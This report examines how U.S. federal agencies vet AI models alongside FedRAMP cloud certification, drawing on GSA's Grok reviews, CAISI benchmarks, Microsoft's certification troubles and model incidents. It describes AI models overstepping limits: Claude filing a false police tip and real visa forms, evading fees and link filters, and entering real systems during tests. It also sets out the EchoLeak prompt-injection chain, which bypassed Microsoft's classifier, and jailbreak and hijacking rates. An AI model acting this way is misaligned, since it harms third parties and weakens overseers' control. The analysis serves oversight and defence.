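The best-documented of these reviews concerns Grok. In July 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies on X, apparently after somebody added an instruction to its system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims. xAI was then negotiating to sell Grok to agencies through GSA, and the deal stalled.

GSA's safety team then examined Grok 3 and Grok 4. An official told FedScoop that the team had tried to reproduce the reported behavior, looked for its root cause and tested for systemic bias (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*). The team gave its results to the office of GSA's chief data officer, which determined that agencies could use Grok 4 "within the AI safety team's guidelines". On September 25, 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents each until March 2027.

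In January 2026, a summary of a 33-page GSA report concluded instead that Grok 4 did not meet the safety and alignment expectations for general federal use. GSA did not publish the report, which became known through The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (February 27, 2026). The report said Grok's failures were more than edge cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, an account of the Journal article, says GSA also considered the model too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate.

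These faults could matter a good deal to a benefits agency. If a caseworker writes that a claimant is obviously faking, a sycophantic model may agree and draft the denial, regardless of the medical evidence in the file. An overly compliant model might write a fake email asking for bank passwords.

The two findings may be compatible. A model can be permitted for use within guidelines without being fit for general use, and the guidelines could have required the protections that "unguarded configurations" lack. The September review was also meant to explain a particular scandal, while the later report apparently covered the model's behavior more broadly. xAI may also have changed the model in the meantime, or one of the reviews may have been poor. Without the reports, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right, or conclude that Grok got worse between September and January.

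Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing arm, replied for the agency. He told The Wall Street Journal that GSA rigorously evaluates frontier models, had followed its established procedures, and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule". "Schedule" almost certainly means GSA's catalog of products that agencies may buy. When xAI first announced in July 2025 that Grok was joining the catalog, CyberScoop explained that the listing would let other agencies buy the model.

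GSA kept Grok off USAi, its platform where federal employees try out models, largely because of safety concerns, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Officials added xAI's logo to the site as instructed, but the site still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Agencies could therefore buy a model that GSA was unwilling to offer on its own platform. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* (April 2026) reported that the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management were using Grok to some degree.

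### The Pentagon's decision

The Defense Department agreed in late February 2026 to allow Grok in classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the department (2026) cites a news report of the deal dated February 23, four days before the Journal's article. GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot* quotes the Journal as reporting that the officials gave their warnings before the agreement.

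The National Security Agency (NSA) had also conducted a classified review of language models in November 2024, and concluded that Grok raised security concerns that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. According to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. A team under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, circulated memos on Grok's safety problems. Johnson resigned in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

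The department may have weighed the test findings and decided that the terms of use mattered more, or it may have planned protections that GSA's "unguarded" tests left out. It was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, while xAI had accepted those terms. Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A readiness to go along with hostile instructions could be an asset there but a serious fault in a chatbot that handles disability claims. In its public statement, the department said only that it was excited to have xAI on board and would soon deploy Grok on its official AI platform.

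In March, Warren asked the department whether it had tested Grok at all, as it normally tests what it buys, and what it had done about the concerns raised by GSA and the NSA.

### Grok's FedRAMP status at each date

The dates don't support the claim that Grok held a FedRAMP High certificate while failing the government's own safety tests.

| Date | Event | FedRAMP status of xAI's own service |
|---|---|---|
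| September 2025 | GSA allows use of Grok 4 within guidelines | None yet; the sales agreement offers an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP |
| January 2026 | GSA summary finds Grok 4 unfit for general federal use | None; the process was still under way in April |
| February 2026 | Pentagon agrees to classified use | None, and FedRAMP doesn't cover classified systems |
| April 2026 | Department of Agriculture sponsors xAI's application | In process for Class D, with no ATOs |

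The last row combines FedScoop's report on the sponsorship with what appears to be xAI's entry on the Marketplace, where FedRAMP listed the status as "Agency Auth In Process" on April 10, 2026. The table covers only the service xAI sells directly. Grok on another company's cloud depends on that company's certification, and Grok 3 was already on Azure when Whitman's team began work.

No certificate ever conflicted with a test result for xAI's service. One could in future, because none of the controls would require xAI to correct the unsafe compliance that GSA described. The authorization process could take a couple of years, according to an estimate from Schellman cited by FedScoop.

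### What CAISI does

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the work described here appeared under the name CAISI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press/ABC News, 2026).

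Developers give CAISI access to their models under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported an expansion of these agreements on May 5. The new agreements were with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Miami Herald reported CAISI's statement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Later in May, the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, removed the section describing the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

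CAISI published detailed results for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek because the administration had told it, in the AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models and publish its findings. American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it built with universities and other agencies. Two of the results concern behavior that FedRAMP's controls don't clearly require anyone to measure.

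Agent hijacking is prompt injection against a model that can use tools. In earlier work described by NIST, CAISI tested for it with AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging, and banking) and gives an agent mock tools in each. The agent has a legitimate task, and the material it reads while doing it contains an attacker's instructions. This closely resembles the example of the claimant's form with instructions hidden in white text.

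In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials, all inside a simulation. An agency would also want to know the underlying rates. If the figure compares two average rates, the American one cannot have been above about 8%, since twelve times that is close to 100%. With 1,000 booby-trapped forms, the benefits agency would face 80 successful attacks at a rate of 8%, but only one at 0.1%.

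The second result concerns jailbreaking, the use of specially worded prompts to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These figures don't measure how the models respond to more elaborate techniques, and newer models have since replaced all seven models tested. But they show that models an official might think interchangeable can respond very differently to the same attack.

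The source calls for some caution, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the evaluation as showing that "American AI dominates", and an agency instructed to examine foreign rivals might choose tests that make them look bad. CAISI's later work partly addresses this concern. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) states that CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it hadn't handicapped the model by mistake. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, an unwelcome result for American companies.

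The V4 Pro evaluation measured ability, not safeguards, but it is a good example of why independent tests are worth having. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the scores with a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model *i* a capability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and takes the probability that the model solves the task to be

p*ᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

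where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI then rescaled the capabilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

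The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied by test. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek's own results showed its model matching American models about two months old, while CAISI's showed it matching GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI doesn't accuse DeepSeek of cheating, and developers tend to report the tests that suit their models. An agency that chooses between models using developers' own figures should expect some selective reporting from all of them.

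### The agreement between CAISI and GSA

As far as NIST's summary shows, none of the 19 benchmarks involved drafting a letter to a claimant. An agreement that CAISI and GSA signed in March 2026 could help produce tests of this kind of work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in users' real workflows on USAi. CAISI and GSA also plan guidelines for testing a system before an agency deploys it, and tools for measuring how well it does its particular job afterward.

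The benefits agency could use a guideline to decide how many case files to include in a trial and how to score the summaries, and it could use the tools to detect a gradual rise in the share of wrong deadlines after the provider changed models. But the announcement gives no date for either, and it doesn't make passing a test a condition for selling a model to the government. GSA presented the partnership as a way for agencies to adopt AI faster as well as more securely.

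### Why CAISI's results became harder to get

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The June 2 order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

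Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House later that month supporting the NSA's role but asking that CAISI be allowed to keep publishing where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. There is a reasonable case for withholding some results, since a report on how a model breaks into networks could help people who want to use it for that. That reasoning seems harder to apply to a report that a model misreads regulations or flatters its users.

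As of November 8, ABC News was still reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. It had no permanent leader, and officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this would let politics or industry influence its findings, while others thought it might bring the center more prominence and money.

Public work on testing methods has continued. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale published in October through a partnership with the center. It is meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. The center also asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can do without it, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated November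 24. An agency can use such documents to learn how to test a model, but they don't include test results for the model it is about to buy.

### Model tests beside a FedRAMP assessment

| | FedRAMP assessment | GSA model review | CAISI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A provider's cloud service, within its assessment scope | A family of models, such as Grok 3 and 4 | Individual models, some of them working as agents with tools |
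| Method | An independent assessor checks that security controls exist and work | Staff send prompts under neutral, ordinary and hostile instructions, and score performance and harm | Staff run models through public and private benchmarks and simulated attacks |
| Published results | Status, class and date, but not the full package | Officials' statements and press accounts of internal reports | Detailed reports on DeepSeek; a halt to model reports from June 2026 |
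| Consequence of failure | Findings go into the package, and FedRAMP can withhold or end certification | GSA may keep the model off USAi, though agencies may still be able to buy it | None automatically; agencies and companies may choose to avoid the model |

FedRAMP is strongest in the bottom row. A provider that fails badly enough loses a certificate it needs for federal business, so it has a reason to fix what the assessor finds. The model tests are much more relevant to the benefits agency's questions about accuracy and hidden text, but xAI could receive a poor result from GSA and still keep its place in the catalog.

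### How far a test result carries

GSA does not publish its pass marks, so even a favorable result is of limited use. "Meets our standards" could mean that a model produced hate speech in none of 10,000 attempts or in 200 of them. Approving models by family adds to the uncertainty, because a later version can refuse different requests from an earlier one. GSA has some reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them. It could still publish the number of attempts, the share that failed and the version tested without revealing the prompts.

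Test results depend just as much on the setup. GSA found Grok unsafe in "unguarded configurations", and the benefits agency might add a strict system prompt and a content filter that would stop many of the same replies. Its setup could also be riskier than the tested one, for instance if the chatbot can open every claimant's file. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, which makes the comparison between models fair but also means the results don't describe any particular agency's application.

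Some models also recognize tests, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the fake inboxes and bank accounts in a hijacking simulation may be easy to spot. This mostly weakens good results, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being graded. If it asks claimants for their passwords even then, the agency has learned something useful. But a model that thinks nothing around it is real might also behave worse than it would with actual claimants.

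## What security failures and model misbehavior show

Incidents involve real mailboxes, servers and websites, so they are less artificial than tests. They can also show whether a certified service has the protections its certificate implies, which no model evaluation measures. How much of the chatbot the certificate covered would hardly matter if it were unreliable on encryption and staff access.

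### Engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department bars foreign persons from its most sensitive data, so Microsoft used U.S. citizens with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

An engineer in China would take a support request, and an escort in the United States would pick it up and join the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort entered them into the government cloud. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these interactions a month. The contractor advertised the job with pay from $18 an hour, and it required a clearance but only preferred specific technical skills. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system,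 said the escorts "would have no idea" if someone ran a malicious script with a harmless name.

The NIST catalog's rule MA-5(1), which is on the Class D list, requires technically qualified escorts for maintenance staff who lack clearances or are not U.S. citizens. If ProPublica's description is accurate, Microsoft supplied escorts, but many of them weren't technically qualified.

Microsoft replied that its workers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, said audit logs and other safeguards made the remaining risk minimal. One escort expected someone to catch a malicious change eventually, but did not know whether that would happen before it did damage. Nobody has shown that an escorted engineer attacked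 a government system.

What Microsoft told the government is also in dispute. The company said its authorization documents described the escort model, but declined to release them. ProPublica later obtained a security plan Microsoft submitted to the Defense Department and found no reference to foreign engineers. If a plan describes only cleared staff entering all maintenance commands, an assessor could confirm it without learning who dictated the commands.

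Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work after the first article. In September 2025, the department banned the practice for all its cloud vendors and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

This matters to the benefits agency even though it isn't part of the Defense Department. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, its government cloud for less sensitive work. Azure OpenAI joined Azure Government's authorization in August 2024, about a year before Microsoft changed its practice. The reporting doesn't establish whether escorted engineers worked on the servers that run the models. If they did, someone who could not lawfully read a case file may have been dictating commands for machines that process case files in readable form.

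### An authorization that the reviewers doubted

In 2026 ProPublica published a second investigation, this one into how FedRAMP authorized GCC High, Microsoft's Office 365 suite for more sensitive government work. FedRAMP's review began in April 2020 and ended with an authorization on December 26, 2024.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where Microsoft encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft said this was too hard to do for every service, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Some months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where along the data's path the encryption happened. Former reviewers said they never got beyond email, and that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the level of detail FedRAMP wanted. By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with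 Microsoft. FedRAMP's interim director then ended the engagement and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

At a meeting that December, the Justice Department, which had used GCC High since 2020, sided with Microsoft. The next summer, a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the suite's many services. The team found fundamental problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, with conditions for continued oversight, largely because several agencies were already using it. People familiar with the package said its cover report listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

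Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, has met the conditions of the authorization, and never received the team's negative findings. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, told ProPublica that the company may have been incompetent at drawing the diagrams, but that FedRAMP had no standard for them. He also argued that FedRAMP approves the assessors and should either accept their conclusions or raise its complaints with them.

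Bergin has a point about the missing standard, and a missing diagram doesn't prove that any data was unencrypted. But a reviewer told Justice officials that the team had found a problem every time it looked inside. Amazon and Google also evidently worked out what FedRAMP wanted. An agency that relies on a High label as evidence of encryption needs someone outside the company to have been able to check that encryption.

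The independent assessors may not have been able to check it either. A former reviewer said that two firms Microsoft hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism that they were unwilling to put in their official reports. Kratos says that it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire, which also assesses Google's certified clouds, didn't answer ProPublica's questions. If the former reviewer is right, a written assessment can be more favorable than the assessor's real opinion, which agencies don't see.

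GSA didn't respond to ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said in general that paying professional auditors doesn't inherently create a conflict of interest, and that they should record problems as formal findings. It also said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies sufficient information to decide.

On that narrow view of its role, FedRAMP did part of its job by attaching a warning to the package. But a White House memorandum from the summer of 2024 had set a higher standard, calling for rigorous reviews and for FedRAMP to validate providers' encryption schemes, which GCC High's reviewers had been unable to do.

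Doubts about GCC High don't apply equally to every High certificate. ProPublica describes the GCC High decision as highly unusual, and GCC High is separate from Azure Government, where agencies use Azure OpenAI. But there is some evidence of a broader problem. Around 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs, found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP had authorized many of the resulting packages despite missing details. FedRAMP became stricter for a time, but by 2026 it had only about two dozen employees, or roughly one for every 27 certified services.

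A provider might also deceive its assessor. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of misleading agencies about whether a cloud platform met FedRAMP's standards. Prosecutors say she told others to hide the system's true state from assessors during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture says it brought the matter to the government, and prosecutors haven't charged the company.

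None of these accounts involves a known theft of data, but hackers have stolen data from FedRAMP-authorized services. In 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into Microsoft's GCC and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The federal board that investigated blamed Microsoft's security lapses for letting the hackers in.

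For the benefits agency, the most useful detail in the GCC High case is that FedRAMP put its warning inside the authorization package. A report there advised agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft. An official who checked only the service's status would have seen that it was authorized and missed the warning.

### EchoLeak

Suppose the benefits agency also gives its caseworkers an assistant that can search their email. An outsider sends a caseworker a message containing instructions meant for the assistant. A few days later, the caseworker asks the assistant about a change in the appeal rules. The assistant searches the mailbox, retrieves the outsider's message along with others, and follows the instructions in it. It then puts confidential text from other messages into a web request to the outsider's server. The caseworker doesn't have to open the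 message or click on anything for this to happen.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that this could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft had already built defenses against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined several bypasses, including one for the classifier Microsoft used to detect hidden instructions and one for its removal of suspicious links.

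Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to install anything, because Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service. This is an advantage of hosted software, since a slow IT department can't leave an agency exposed for months after the fix is ready. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* likewise found no evidence of malicious use.

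Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3, or "critical", on a standard scale from 0 to 10, while the government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or "high", according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings treated the flaw as a security vulnerability, even though a model's behavior made it possible.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw similar to EchoLeak in the same product, discovered in February 2024. It let an attacker collect sensitive information from a user's inbox and hide it in a link, but the data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, which needed no click. The assistant Amazon Q for Business also had a weakness that could leak data, and Amazon responded by no longer displaying links.

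#### Whether the controls would have stopped it

The public vulnerability records name the product but don't show whether the flaw affected a version covered by a FedRAMP assessment. One can still ask what the controls would have done.

The access controls, AC-3 and AC-6, would not have helped much. Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it, so it could leak only what the victim was allowed to read, but for a caseworker that might include hundreds of claimants' records. Restricting Copilot to a single case file would defeat the purpose of an assistant meant to search a whole mailbox.

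SI-10, which covers input checking, is the control that most obviously applies. Microsoft's classifier was a reasonable way to implement it and probably went further than the control requires, but the researchers still got past it. A provider could therefore satisfy SI-10, pass its assessment and still have the vulnerability.

The best protection would have been to control where the data could go. AC-4 requires a system to enforce rules on information flow, and SC-7 requires it to control communications at its boundaries. If the service had refused every request to an unapproved address, Copilot could still have followed the hidden instructions, but the data could not have left. However, the controls let the provider decide which flows to approve, and an assistant that can't load anything from the web is less useful.

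A related attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request that carried the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the customer's security software. If the same thing happened to the benefits agency's assistant, the agency might have to depend on the provider's monitoring under SI-4. OpenAI received a report of ShadowLeak in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, and there was no sign that anyone had used it against the public.

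FedRAMP's rules would have helped most after the discovery of EchoLeak. Microsoft took at least three months to finish the patch, well beyond the 30 days that the older RA-5 allowed for high-risk findings, although it may have put partial protections in place earlier. In a certified service, that delay would have given FedRAMP and agencies specific grounds to object.

### Claude on government websites

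In EchoLeak, an attacker supplied the bad instructions. No attacker was involved in the cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude models:

- Using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- Submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- Getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
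- Using link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for opening web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The examples in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) include a university's server and a state agency's database, which Claude queried without paying.

In the best-known example, Claude used the Philadelphia police website on July 18 to submit a tip with invented information about an unsolved homicide. The police marked it as spam and didn't investigate. They learned where it came from only when Anthropic told them in October.

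In another case, described in 杨's *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a mock government form. Either the form failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. The model then found the real form and submitted it, although its instructions prohibited that. This case may be connected to one in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), which says Anthropic's tests sent 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department hadn't processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them.

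Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. The tools blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging, but those cases prompted the tools' development, so the result is weak evidence of how they will do on new ones.

None of this seems to have happened in a certified service, since it all came from Anthropic's own tests and internal use. But the tendency to work around an obstacle comes at least partly from the model, so moving the model to a certified cloud doesn't remove it.

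Suppose the benefits agency gives its chatbot a web browser and asks it to check whether a claimant owns property. The county charges a fee for its records. The chatbot gets around the payment page and returns the right answer, so a federal agency has taken county records without paying for them. Yet the provider's service has checked the agency's credential, encrypted the request and logged it correctly, and no case file has leaked.

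The agency could prevent this by applying least privilege and letting the browser open only approved sites. The agency has to set up this restriction because its own application runs the browser. The link-shortening cases show why someone should also test whether the chatbot can get around it. A shortened link reveals its destination only after the browser follows it, so a filter that checks only the first address could let the chatbot reach a forbidden site. A penetration tester would know this trick but might not think of the chatbot using it.

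### Containment failures in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models were off, as is normal in such tests.

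The misconfiguration was an ordinary security failure, the kind a FedRAMP assessor should be good at finding. Testers could have checked the isolation simply by trying to open an outside website from the test environment. Doing this before each series of tests would probably have prevented all four incidents, even if Claude had been no more cautious.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a fifth incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. An assessor checking the network against its approved settings would have found nothing wrong, because AISI had approved the connection. Preventing this would have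 required either stricter limits on the model's access or a model that respected the scope of its task.

### Which controls applied

The last two columns of this table are inferences from the text of the controls. The "probably not" entries in the third column are also inferences, based on where the tests took place.

| Case | What failed | In a FedRAMP scope? | Relevant controls | Would full compliance have prevented it? |
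|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital escorts | Many escorts couldn't judge the commands they entered; no proven attack | Yes, including GCC | MA-5(1), escorts for maintenance staff | Largely, because escorts must be technically qualified |
| GCC High review | Reviewers couldn't confirm how Microsoft protected data in transit; no proven leak | Yes, from December 2024 | SC-8, encryption; RA-5, vulnerabilities; CA-2, assessment | Unknown, because the doubt was about compliance itself |
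| 2023 email theft | Hackers took advantage of Microsoft's security lapses | Yes, GCC | Ordinary security controls, depending on the lapse | Possibly |
| EchoLeak | Hidden instructions could make Copilot leak data; no known exploitation | Not established | SI-10, inputs; AC-4 and SC-7, routes out | Not reliably, unless the provider blocked unapproved destinations |
| Four break-ins during tests | A misconfiguration gave Claude internet access, and it entered real systems | Probably not | SC-7, boundaries; CM-6, settings | Probably, if someone had tested the isolation |
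| UK AISI test | Claude exceeded its task while using approved internet access | Probably not | AC-6, least privilege | Only if the institute had approved less access |
| False tip and government forms | Claude submitted real forms | Probably not | AC-6, least privilege | Only if the permitted sites excluded the forms |
| Fees, tokens and shortened links | Claude worked around restrictions | Probably not | AC-3, access; AC-4, information flow | Partly, if the restrictions had withstood workarounds |

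The escorts and the GCC High review raise doubts about whether Microsoft met existing requirements, a problem that better assessments could fix. In the later cases, a provider or tester could meet the same requirements and still be surprised by the model's behavior, because the controls limit what a model can reach but don't determine what it will try to do.

The limits can still be very effective. A chatbot with no browser can't file a visa application, even if filing one would complete its task. But no row of the table covers a chatbot that gives the wrong appeal deadline, an error that restricting its access would not prevent.

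### Why incidents don't give failure rates

Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs in which Claude misbehaved, so an agency can't use it to estimate how often a chatbot with a browser would do something similar.

Where Anthropic does give numbers, they differ enormously. Claude took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK institute's 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that test was probably between about 11% and 35%. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts in its own records and found only the four break-ins it already knew about, which would be a rate of less than one in 100 million.

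Neither figure is a good estimate for the benefits agency. In the UK test, a powerful model was told to attack a network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access available. Claude probably had no chance to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts, since the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million for possible signs of internet access. Anthropic also counted only severe incidents in that search, so a false police tip wouldn't have qualified.

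The number of incidents found also depends on the search method. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth incident in it.

All these cases are public because somebody looked for them and disclosed them. ProPublica's reporters obtained internal documents, Aim Labs searched Copilot for flaws, and Anthropic reviewed its own records. A company that never searched its transcripts would have a cleaner public record than Anthropic, but might have a worse model. Microsoft's problems also don't show that Amazon or Google has better security overall, though the reviewers' comments about the diagrams are some evidence in their favor.

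Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House responded to Anthropic's cases by requiring AI companies to report incidents. The new rule could increase the number of reported incidents next year even if the models behave no worse.

Most of the model incidents happened in tests or commercial products, and few if any in High environments. High environments could be safer, and their tighter access controls give some reason to think so. It could also be that fewer people are looking for incidents there. Providers may keep no prompts from government customers, and they don't have to report a false answer that leaves federal data intact. Police in Philadelphia had a false tip from Claude in their files for more than two months and considered it spam.

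## Who must assess model behavior, and whether FedRAMP should

The agency using a hosted model is usually responsible for catching its false answers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, assigns that responsibility. OMB's director, Russell Vought, has signed three memoranda on AI, and none of them assigns it to FedRAMP.

On April 3, 2025, OMB issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, on how they buy it. In December it added *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or M-26-04, on the truthfulness and political neutrality of the language models agencies buy. All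 three exempt national security systems. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for governance tools of this kind, which turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow.

### Which uses count as high-impact

The memo on use requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, but its rules on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, a person's civil rights, health or access to government services. The classification depends on what an agency uses the model for, so the same version of Claude could be high-impact in one office and not in another.

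OMB's list of purposes it presumes to be high-impact includes deciding requests for critical benefits, checking whether people remain eligible, and detecting fraud. Writing letters about opening hours wouldn't qualify as high-impact. An agency can overcome the presumption, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can revisit the decision at any time.

A use may still be high-impact when a caseworker makes the final decision, because the definition applies with or without human oversight. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of such a decision without being a principal basis for it. If the caseworker reads the model's summary alongside the full file, the agency can fairly argue that the summary is only an aid. That argument is much weaker if the caseworker reads only the summary.

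OMB's two memos word the definition differently. The memo on buying uses "the primary basis" and cites the memo on use as its source, but the wording there is "a principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so an agency that copied the buying memo's wording into its procedures could exempt a tool that OMB meant to cover.

### The benefits agency's second approval

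Suppose the benefits agency now wants the model to read each disability claim and recommend approval or denial. This use is almost certainly high-impact, and it requires two approvals. In the ATO, an official accepts the security risk. In the other, which the memo on use makes separate from the ATO, an official accepts the risk of using AI for this purpose. OMB encourages agencies to assign the second decision to someone accountable for the program's results, who may not be the person who signs the ATO.

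Because the provider's service is certified, the agency inherits much of the evidence for the first approval, but very little for the second.

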